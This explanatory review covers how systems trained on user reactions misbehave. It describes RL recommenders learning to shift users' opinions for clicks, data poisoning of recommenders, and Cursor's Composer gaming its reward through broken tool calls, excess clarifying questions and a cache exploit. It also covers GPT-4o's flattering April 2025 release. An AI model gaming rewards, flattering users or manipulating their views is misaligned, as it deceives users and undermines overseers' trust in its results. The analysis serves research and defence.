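Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning may learn to change people's opinions because doing so gets more clicks. They call this user tampering. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can influence a user's interests and would gain by doing so. The system "exploits" it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations couldn't affect interests. An operator can test for exploitation precisely, but only in a simulation where it can switch off the effect of recommendations on interests.

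The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users differ in how likely they are to click on each kind of article. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for either of the others. Being shown articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This rule draws on studies in which people who saw opposing views on social media became more entrenched.

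With left-wing and right-wing users, the trained system went through three stages. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed articles from different sources to identify the user's side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often. The system didn't follow this pattern with the centrist, whose interests it couldn't change. It behaved the same way with users who weren't part of its training.

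A small calculation shows why the unpopular articles come early. Suppose one right-wing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by 2 percentage points. Showing it instead of a left-wing article loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. With 20 recommendations left, it adds 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 expected clicks, which more than makes up for the loss, but with ten left it adds only 0.2.

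Of the experiments so far, this one comes closest to planning, because the system's choices depend on estimates of future reward. But the system does not explicitly represent opinions, and has learned only that certain recommendations tend to come before more clicks.

Tampering earned little more reward than a crude strategy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the harmful strategy although a safer one was almost as good. The result could also reassure operators, who might lose very little reward by ruling tampering out. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a simple form of Q-learning on five users, and they acknowledge that this is weak evidence of how tampering would appear in a real service. They also criticise Krueger and colleagues for using population-based training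 with small networks instead of the reinforcement learning that recommenders use.

### Penalising a change of taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a recommender will change people before it is released. The paper describes a user's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, and multiplies the two lists to get engagement. Tastes can't be observed directly, so the researchers train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model estimates the tastes that would explain each choice and learns how those tastes change. It can then simulate how the same people would respond to a recommender they have never used.

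Engineers also have to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe shifts" and treat departures from these as suspect, rather than trying to define bad changes. In the first, the user's tastes stay as they were at the start. In the second, tastes develop as they would under random recommendations, which they call "natural preference shifts".

Suppose a user's interests in cooking and politics are (1, 0) at the start and (0, 1) after months of political videos. A political video, also (0, 1), now scores 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for engagement, which is the full score in a system that measures only current engagement. Judged by the user's original tastes, it scores 0. Carroll and colleagues add three scores: engagement judged by current tastes, by original tastes and by the tastes the user would have had with random recommendations. Training on the sum penalizes the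 system for shifting users' tastes toward things they would not otherwise have liked.

They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that the available content can satisfy. They also made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving other users towards those tastes. The table compares short-sighted systems with systems trained by reinforcement learning over ten steps, with and without the penalty.

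| System | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement but recommended things that users would originally have slightly disliked. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far, so making a recommender short-sighted does not stop it from changing its users.

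The penalised long-horizon system has the highest sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum. Its engagement was 30% lower than that of the unpenalised system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would, since gains of 1% count as successes in the live tests described in earlier sections.

For those results, the researchers trained the systems with the true rules that governed the simulated users, but a real operator would have only the learned model. When they trained with the learned model instead, the penalty still worked, giving a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without it. The model's estimates ranked the two systems correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalised system was 7.17, more than twice the true value. The model also relies on an assumption about how people choose between items, which could be wrong for real users.

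Carroll and colleagues simulate a policy that stays fixed after release, but a recommender that learns online keeps changing. For a model that updates every minute, engineers would also have to simulate the updates, using clicks from simulated users, and errors would build up at every step.

### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

The simulations with long horizons are less relevant to deployed recommenders that are trained only to get the next click. Many of the systems in earlier sections learn mainly from quick reactions. For example, X's model predicts likes and replies, and TAGR predicts whether someone will enter a live stream. But some large platforms now train on later behaviour.

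In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues describe the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page. It uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of a ranking, and its reward is based on what users do during a session. A session is much longer than one click, but much shorter than the months over which somebody's politics might change. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest model trained on whether people returned to images they had saved, within a day or within a week. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%.

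Companies also choose between versions of a recommender using measures that take longer to observe than the ones the models train on. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes Pinterest tests lasting three to four weeks. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test on Kuaishou's main feed in which time in the app rose by 0.351% and a seven-day measure of retention rose by 0.048%.

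At YouTube, language-model agents now help choose changes to the ranking model. One agent proposes changes every day and tests them on stored data. Another picks the most promising for live experiments and ranks them by business measures that take days or weeks to arrive. Engineers supply the first idea and review the final results. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run roughly one to ten. *AgentX* (2026) describes another production system whose agents design, launch and learn from live tests of recommenders.

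The YouTube agents can also rewrite the reward. One of their changes added a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with the site, which raised the main measure for that part of YouTube by 0.17% and a measure for the whole of YouTube by 0.05%. Over two weeks, they tuned four reward settings using only live results.

Like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, this setup has many candidates and selects among them using delayed results. But the agents choose optimisers, designs and rewards instead of copying a lucky model's parameters every few steps. They also have limits on how far some measures may move. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't name these measures or test whether any gain came from changing users.

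Optimising over a longer horizon can also protect people. A misleading headline gets a click today, but if readers feel cheated and stay away, a system that counts next week's visits will learn to avoid such headlines. But a measure such as next week's visits rises both when people are satisfied and when they have formed a habit they regret. The central premise is partly true. Deployed systems do optimise beyond the next click, mostly over a session or a few days, and companies select them by their results over weeks, but neither fact shows that the systems gain by changing what people want.

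### Experiments on real people

The simulations assume that recommendations change tastes or opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues tested that assumption on people. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and recruited 8,883 participants in the United States for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some participants got two recommendations from each side, while others got three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

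The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. Opinions barely moved, though the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The researchers found only two shifts, both in the third experiment. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who started with a conservative video did so by 0.05. In a fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than ones that didn't.

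This is good evidence against the idea that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalises most viewers. It is much weaker evidence about years of use, because participants watched for only 23 minutes on average. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If 1% of participants had moved by half the scale, the average would have moved by 0.005, far too little for the experiments to detect. The recommendations also didn't adapt to each participant's history or learn from it, so the experiments didn't test whether a system that trains on people's reactions would learn a more effective way to change them.

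A longer experiment on a real platform did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other side.

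Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Among those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. People who later leave the algorithm keep following the accounts they found through it, so those accounts still shape their chronological feed. This makes earlier experiments harder to interpret. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed and found no effect on political attitudes. The algorithm may have had no influence, or it may have influenced users before the switch in ways that lasted.

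Only about 1,200 participants in the X experiment started on the chronological feed, and they may not be typical because they had turned down X's default. The experiment also compares X's whole algorithm with no algorithm, so it can't separate the effect of online learning from that of a fixed ranking rule. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when people switched to the algorithm, but a feed can be more engaging without changing anyone's opinions.

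Effects on feelings can appear much faster. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose with posts in chronological order. The algorithm's choices made readers feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations. These were reactions to particular posts and may not last.

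Recommendations can therefore change what people watch, whom they follow and sometimes what they think. None of these experiments tested whether a recommender gained from the change, or whether it had learned to cause the change through training. A direct test would assign people for several months to two systems that differ only in how far ahead they are trained to optimise, and then give everyone the same feed. If people from the long-horizon group had become easier to predict or more inclined towards content that system could easily supply, that would be evidence that training had rewarded the change. Such a test would expose people to the harm being studied, which makes it hard to justify outside a company that already runs both systems.

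### Which changes are illegitimate

Even perfect measurements would not show which changes an operator should prevent. One person may discover jazz through a music service and be glad of it for life, while another may come to spend every evening watching political arguments. In both cases, recommendations changed what the person wants, and engagement rose.

Carroll and colleagues use two standards for judging whether a change in taste is safe, and both give odd results. If the standard is a user's original tastes, someone who has come to love jazz counts as having been led astray. Random recommendations aren't a neutral standard either, because they reflect what creators upload, and creators upload what the existing recommender rewards. The researchers would have preferred to use the tastes people would develop if they could see everything and choose freely, but no one can collect that data.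 They accept that their method will sometimes penalise harmless changes.

Krueger and colleagues want to remove the reward for changing people without adding a reward for keeping them the same. Under their approach, the system loses no reward when a good argument changes a reader's mind, while under Carroll and colleagues' penalty it would score higher by not showing the argument. But the short-sighted systems in Carroll and colleagues' simulation changed people a good deal with no reward for doing so. Removing the incentive prevents one cause of harm, so an operator would still have to look for changes the system wasn't rewarded for.

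Asking users whether they approve seems simpler, and it would give the operator a check on engagement data, since clicks are only an indirect guide to people's values, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. But the answer depends on when the operator asks. A person who says in January that they want to watch less may say in June that they are happy watching more. The June answer could reflect a considered change of mind or the recommender's influence.

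The X users who began following conservative accounts are a hard case because they chose to follow them, and nothing in the experiment suggests that anyone deceived them, but they would have been less likely to do so with a different feed. Most people never learn what a different feed would have shown them. An operator could let users compare the two, or warn them when their recommendations have narrowed. Either would give people some say in how they change without requiring engineers to decide which opinions are acceptable.

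## Fake engagement and organised users as sources of training data

If a recommender trains on what users watch, skip and save, anyone who can produce enough of that behaviour can deliberately change what it recommends to others. Some people do this with fake accounts, which security researchers call data poisoning when it corrupts a model's training. Others are real users who agree to act together. Likes from bots, fan-club members and strangers who enjoyed the song all become the same kind of record in the training data.

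### One song in each playlist

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested what fans could achieve by adding one new song to each playlist they own, a limit meant to keep the playlists worth listening to. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer has deployed to all its users. The model uses the songs already in a playlist to recommend what should come next. They trained it on 980,000 playlists from US Spotify users and let random groups of fans control between 0.001% and 2% of the data.

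The study measured a group's success by "amplification", which is the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of training playlists that the group changed. If a group changes 0.1% of the playlists and the model then recommends the song for 0.5% of the others, the amplification is 5.

The result depended mostly on where the groups placed the song. Groups with 0.02% of the playlists got no recommendations for the song when they inserted it at random or always in the same place. When they put it directly after the rarest song in each playlist, the amplification was 22.8. The model has thousands of examples of what follows a hit, so one more has little effect. But nearly half of the songs in the data occur only once, and a single insertion may be the model's only evidence of what follows such a rare song.

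Amplification reached about 25 at best, or 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in the training data. The paper is inconsistent about the smallest group that can achieve this. Its abstract gives less than 0.01% of the data, while the detailed results give 0.025%, or about 250 playlists. With 250 playlists, an amplification of 25 means the model recommends the song for about 0.6% of other playlists. Larger groups did better by placing the song just before popular songs. With 2% of the playlists, they reached an amplification of 10, which means the model recommended the song for one playlist in five.

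Every recommendation the new song gains is one that another song loses. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that these losses fell on songs of all levels of popularity, and they found no sign that any particular artist suffered. Even for groups with more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a song that was relevant to the listener. Overall accuracy barely changed. But the experiment covered only one campaign at a time, and the losses would accumulate if many fan clubs did the same.

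### From eighteen passes to one

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained the model in batches, with 18 passes through the stored playlists, whereas an online learner usually makes only one. They also measured how the number of passes affected groups with 0.1% of the playlists.

| Passes through the data | Amplification, song placed after a rare song | Amplification, song placed at random |
|---|---|---|
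| 1 | 0.02 | 4.10 |
| 2 | 7.97 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 19.45 | 2.51 |
| 12 | 25.79 | 4.23 |
| 18 | 16.38 | 3.36 |

Each figure is an average of five runs that varied a lot. The 4.10 in the top row, for example, is consistent with one run with an amplification of about 20 and four with none.

The model in the top row made only one pass from scratch, so it has barely learned which songs go together. A deployed online learner may have been training for months, so this result doesn't show that careful placement fails against one. A fairer test would take the fully trained model and train it for one pass on the fans' playlists.

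Under either schedule, new evidence should have the most effect where the model has little. The particular tactic may not work under both, because a filter like Monolith's, which ignores rare IDs, would leave the rarest songs without embeddings. But 250 fans who all add the same new song would help it pass the filter.

Online learning also makes timing matter more. If a service's users edit a million playlists a day, 250 fans who each edit one supply 0.025% of the day's data. If they all do so within the same ten minutes, they supply about 3.6% of the data the model trains on in that time.

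The findings about other songs are the least likely to carry over to a live service, because the researchers tested a finished model and nobody reacted to its recommendations. In a live service, listeners would skip or save the new song, and the model would train on their reactions. The effect of the fans' work would fade if listeners skipped the song, but if they liked it, the fans would in effect have done some exploring that the recommender hadn't.

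*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) shows in theory that when users with majority tastes care about those with minority tastes, they can coordinate their clicks to improve recommendations overall without making anyone's worse. In its models, the platform also benefits, so an operator that discarded all coordinated behaviour could end up with a worse recommender. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that a star who needs no help, or one person with thousands of playlists, could use the same methods.

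### Stolen royalties

Michael Smith of North Carolina used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and automated programs to stream them billions of times between 2017 and 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

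The proven harm in Smith's case was financial. Prosecutors said the royalties would otherwise have gone to legitimate artists and songwriters, according to The Record. Smith's fake streams earned royalties whether or not a real person heard the songs, so the fraud could succeed without a recommender's help. The conviction didn't require proof that a recommender had learned from the streams. They may have entered the services' training data, but the case doesn't establish that they did, or that anyone's recommendations changed.

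### How many fake accounts it takes

Researchers have often assumed that poisoning a recommender requires controlling at least 1% of its users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurable effects with 0.05%, which would be 500 accounts on the same platform. The study tested three types of recommender on four public datasets. In one test on Amazon book data, fake accounts equal to 0.1% of users put the chosen item among the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the real users tested. With 0.05%, the figure was 0.38%. The closest earlier method achieved nothing at either level.

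These attacks did not have to get past a live platform's bot detection, and they assumed that the attacker had some of the platform's data or similar data. Some of the datasets are also small. In one with 6,000 users, 0.05% is three accounts. On a service with 100 million users, Smith's 10,000 bots would have been 0.01% of users, a smaller share than Mao and colleagues tried.

*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated what happens after an attack, when ordinary users react to the recommendations and those reactions feed back into the system. With a ranking by popularity, the promoted items' share of ordinary users' recommendations rose by 47 percentage points on music data but by less than 3 on news data. A popularity ranking only counts recent activity, so even the larger rise required no change in a model's parameters.

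A film recommender that the researchers retrained on the fake data was much harder to manipulate. Fake profiles amounting to 15% of users had almost no effect, and at 25% the promoted film gained about 3.5 points. Profiles that interacted only with the promoted film had almost no effect at any level, which suggests bots that play only their owner's songs might not change what other people hear.

The two papers' results seem to differ by a factor of hundreds, and much of that gap comes from counting different things. If 1.14% of users see an item in one of 20 places, the item takes up less than 0.06% of all places, which would look like zero in Li and colleagues' results. So an attacker may be able to reach a few people with few accounts, but need far more to take a noticeable share of everyone's feed.

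### What Tay shows about learning

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is often cited as a precedent for users corrupting a system that learns from them. According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Tay used its conversations as training data, and hostile users skewed the data with racist and offensive language. Microsoft had encouraged this view of Tay. It promised at launch that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", and its first statement about the offensive replies also referred to the bot's learning (Fortune, 2016).

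Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. By then the bot had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. That is more than one tweet a second, far too many for staff to check individually. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The company also apologised and said that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability.

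None of this shows that Tay's parameters changed after launch. Users got some of the offensive tweets by telling the bot to "repeat after me", and a program can repeat a sentence without learning anything. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built in that feature or Tay picked it up. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot* (2016) objects to the word "learning" and describes a system that worked users' text into its replies. If Tay stored and reused text, that would be closer to a history update than to online learning. The case is better evidence of the need for filtering, since Fortune reports that Microsoft had apparently not even blocked common racist terms.

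### A burst of fake views

A small calculation shows how the same attack affects the two kinds of training. Take a video that 20% of viewers finish. An online learner estimates this rate and moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new label, which is 1 if the viewer finishes and 0 if not. Now bots finish the video 100 times in a row. The estimate rises to

1 − 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 70.7%.

After 300 more views by real people, it has fallen on average to

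0.2 + 0.507 × 0.99³⁰⁰ = 22.5%.

A batch model that averages 10,000 stored genuine views and the same 100 fake ones estimates 2,100/10,100, or 20.8%, far below 70%. This small error lasts until engineers delete the fake views or enough genuine ones arrive to dilute them. The online learner's error is much larger, and although most of it fades sooner, the service may show the video to a great many people in the meantime.

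Recovery also depends on people seeing the item. If the bots skip the video 100 times instead, the online estimate falls from 20% to 7.3%. The recommender may then stop showing it, and without genuine views the estimate stays at 7.3%. Genuine data can therefore correct fake praise more easily than fake dislike, unless the system explores.

Batch retraining gives the operator more time to filter out fake engagement. If a service retrains at midnight and its fraud team identifies the bots by evening, the model never trains on their views. With online learning, those views may affect recommendations within minutes, and the operator then has to roll back the model or wait for genuine data to correct it.

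Online learning can make precise attacks harder. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) began the systematic study of data poisoning attacks on online learners in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, after most earlier work had assumed a stored dataset. According to *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), it is more realistic to assume that attackers know only the data that has already arrived. They must then predict both what other users will do and how the model will change, as *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) points out. These predictions matter less to an attacker who only wants to flood the system with likes.

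### What filtering costs newcomers

The simplest defence is delayed admission, holding each interaction back from training, perhaps for an hour, while fraud checks run. This gives up some of the freshness that online learning is meant to provide. New items lose the most because the model has no older data on them to fall back on. New users needn't lose as much, because the system can keep updating their histories while it holds back the training labels.

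Rate limits restrict how many accounts one device or internet address can register, or how many training examples one account or item can contribute in an hour. Students who share a connection in a residence can look like a bot farm, and a limit on items slows a genuinely popular item as much as one promoted by fake engagement. Limits on accounts don't stop fans who each make a single edit.

Operators can also give some accounts less weight in training. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) describes trust scores based on signals such as an account's age, connections and history. Suppose 1,000 established users hear a song and 20% like it, while 500 new accounts all like it. Without weighting, the model learns a rate of 700/1,500, or 47%. If each new account counts a tenth as much as an established one, the rate is 250/1,050, or 24%. The lower estimate is much more accurate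 if the new accounts are bots, but it is about half the true rate if they belong to real fans who joined recently. Fraudsters can also let their accounts age before using them, which makes age a less reliable signal.

Anomaly detection flags accounts that behave unusually or act in clusters. When fakes are rare, it can flag more real users than fakes. If 1,000 of a million accounts are fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users will flag 950 fakes and 9,990 real people. New users and people with unusual tastes are probably more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

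In Li and colleagues' simulation, a penalty on synchronised activity reduced the promoted items' exposure in all six settings tested, while making the recommendations more varied sometimes increased it. The penalty relied on a perfect signal of which activity was synchronised, which no real platform has. Even a perfect signal wouldn't distinguish fraud from legitimate activity, since fans, protesters and people responding to an emergency also act together. Li and colleagues recommend using such signals to slow an item's spread, start an audit or look for corroboration, rather than to suppress the item automatically.

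## Two AI products trained on user reactions

A model trained on user reactions can also go wrong without fraud, when the reward that engineers calculate from those reactions doesn't match what users need. This happened at two companies that update their models at very different speeds. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has deployed new versions of its models several times a day. OpenAI updates its chatbot ChatGPT in distinct releases, and in April 2025 it withdrew one within days because the model had become too flattering. The figures for Cursor below are the company's own.

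### When to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next each time they type a character or move the cursor. It can show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In effect, it is a recommender that shows one item or none, and its label is whether the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a September 2025 company post, that it handled over 400 million requests a day.

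Wrong suggestions distract people, so the system has to learn when to stay silent. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a separate filter for this in 2022. A small model looked at 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the main model to learn silence itself, so they gave each outcome a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

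0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, showing it earns 0.15 on average, compared with 0 for showing nothing. At 10%, showing it earns −0.15 on average, so it is better to show nothing. The two options are equal at 25%, and engineers can move that threshold by changing the rewards. With 0.9 for an accepted suggestion and −0.1 for a rejected one, the threshold would be 10%. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of jumps to other places in the code.

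### Learning from a press of the Tab key

Nobody tells the model what p is. Cursor trains it with a policy-gradient method, which lets a model choose partly at random and then makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. The update follows the average of

R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model did, π(a | s) is the probability it gave to doing that, and R is the reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the model's parameters.

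The one-weight model from the cooking example can also be used here, with its logistic function giving the probability of showing a suggestion. At w = 0, this probability is 50% and the slope of its logarithm is 0.5. If the programmer accepts the suggestion and the learning rate is 0.1, w rises by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.0375, and the probability of showing such a suggestion rises to 50.9%. If the programmer rejects it, w falls by 0.0125 and the probability falls to 49.7%. Three rejections therefore cancel one acceptance, which corresponds to the threshold of 25%.

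When the model shows nothing, R is 0 and w doesn't change. So in this simplified version, the model has to keep exploring, as Yahoo's recommender did, to learn whether programmers would now welcome a suggestion it has stopped making.

The calculation is valid only if the logged suggestions came from the model that engineers are updating. Suppose a model writes long suggestions only when the next step is obvious, and programmers accept 40% of them. Training makes the model offer long suggestions more often, including when the next step is less obvious, where programmers accept only 10%. The old log contains almost none of those cases, so more training on it would make long suggestions even more common. Inverse propensity scoring can correct for this only while the new model still resembles the old one.

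Cursor instead releases each new version to users and collects fresh reactions. Releasing a version and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. Each step produces a checkpoint that someone could test, so the method falls between Monolith's continuous updates and ordinary batch retraining.

Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If both models received the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but rejected fewer. For example, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the post doesn't give the length of the comparison, the number of users or the uncertainty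 in the results.

Acceptance is also a rough label. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who reads a suggestion for 12 seconds before taking it would be recorded as rejecting it. Conversely, people can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

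### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Cursor later trained Composer in a similar way. Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Engineers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Daily Dose of DS, an online course, dates their account to March 2026.

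Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' exchanges with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It needs such large batches because the reactions are noisy. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if the tests show no significant loss of quality.

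In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. Edit survival is a better label than acceptance because it reflects what the programmer thought later. The post again omits the test's length and size.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file, and sometimes makes an invalid call. The engineers at first discarded those examples from training, so invalid calls could never earn a negative reward, and Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

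The arithmetic is the same as for Tab's silence, but nobody intended the broken calls. If a valid attempt at a hard task has an expected reward of −0.2, a broken call worth 0 is better. Broken calls can become more common even if training never rewards them. Suppose Composer makes a valid attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. If penalties for failed attempts push the 90% down to 80%, broken calls must rise to 20%, because the probabilities add up to 100%. The fix was to keep broken calls in the data and count them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the problem.

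Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, which makes this fault harder to recognise, but the reward put no limit on how much Composer could gain by asking them. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if the engineers hadn't caught this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it. They don't publish the new formula.

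They argue that live training makes such exploits more likely but also harder to sustain. A model in a simulation can cheat its way to a high score without anyone objecting, but people trying to get work done will notice, so each exploit is in effect a bug report. They add that a rising reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". This assumes away the difficulty, because both exploits arose where the reward failed to capture what users wanted. Users can also report only the problems they see. If Composer writes a login page that works but exposes passwords, the edit stays in the codebase, nobody complains, and both published measures of user satisfaction would count it as a success.

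Slow changes can also get past the tests. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 33 versions in a week. If each edited 1% less often than the last, and the tests allowed a 2% drop between versions, every version would pass, but the rate of editing would fall by 28% over the week (0.99³³ ≈ 0.72). Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would catch this.

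Exploits can also occur in simulated training, without live users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model that had to rebuild deleted features as a training exercise. In one case, it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache. Cursor found this with monitoring tools as well.

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. Its newer models have arrived as named releases. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training data that includes trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it about how people work with code and tools. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* reports the company's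 widest pre-deployment testing so far. Neither announcement mentions the five-hour cycle.

### The flattering release of April 2025

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write replies to prompts, scores them with several reward signals and makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A click on one of these buttons is closer to an explicit preference than a press of the Tab key, because people click to give an opinion. But the opinion is about one reply at one moment, and people tend to like replies that agree with them.

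An extra signal can reverse a choice. For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Neither signal has changed between the two rows. Above a weight of about 43%, training favours flattery.

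OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared on 29 April according to VentureBeat (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said the update had combined several changes, including the thumbs signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

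The update generally did well in tests on stored prompts, including tests of behaviour, and users who tried it in a small A/B test liked it. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, although its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said that this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

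Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's account says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss flattery. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

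In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy may not be enough, because HH also did better on daily returns, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up.

### Five days in service

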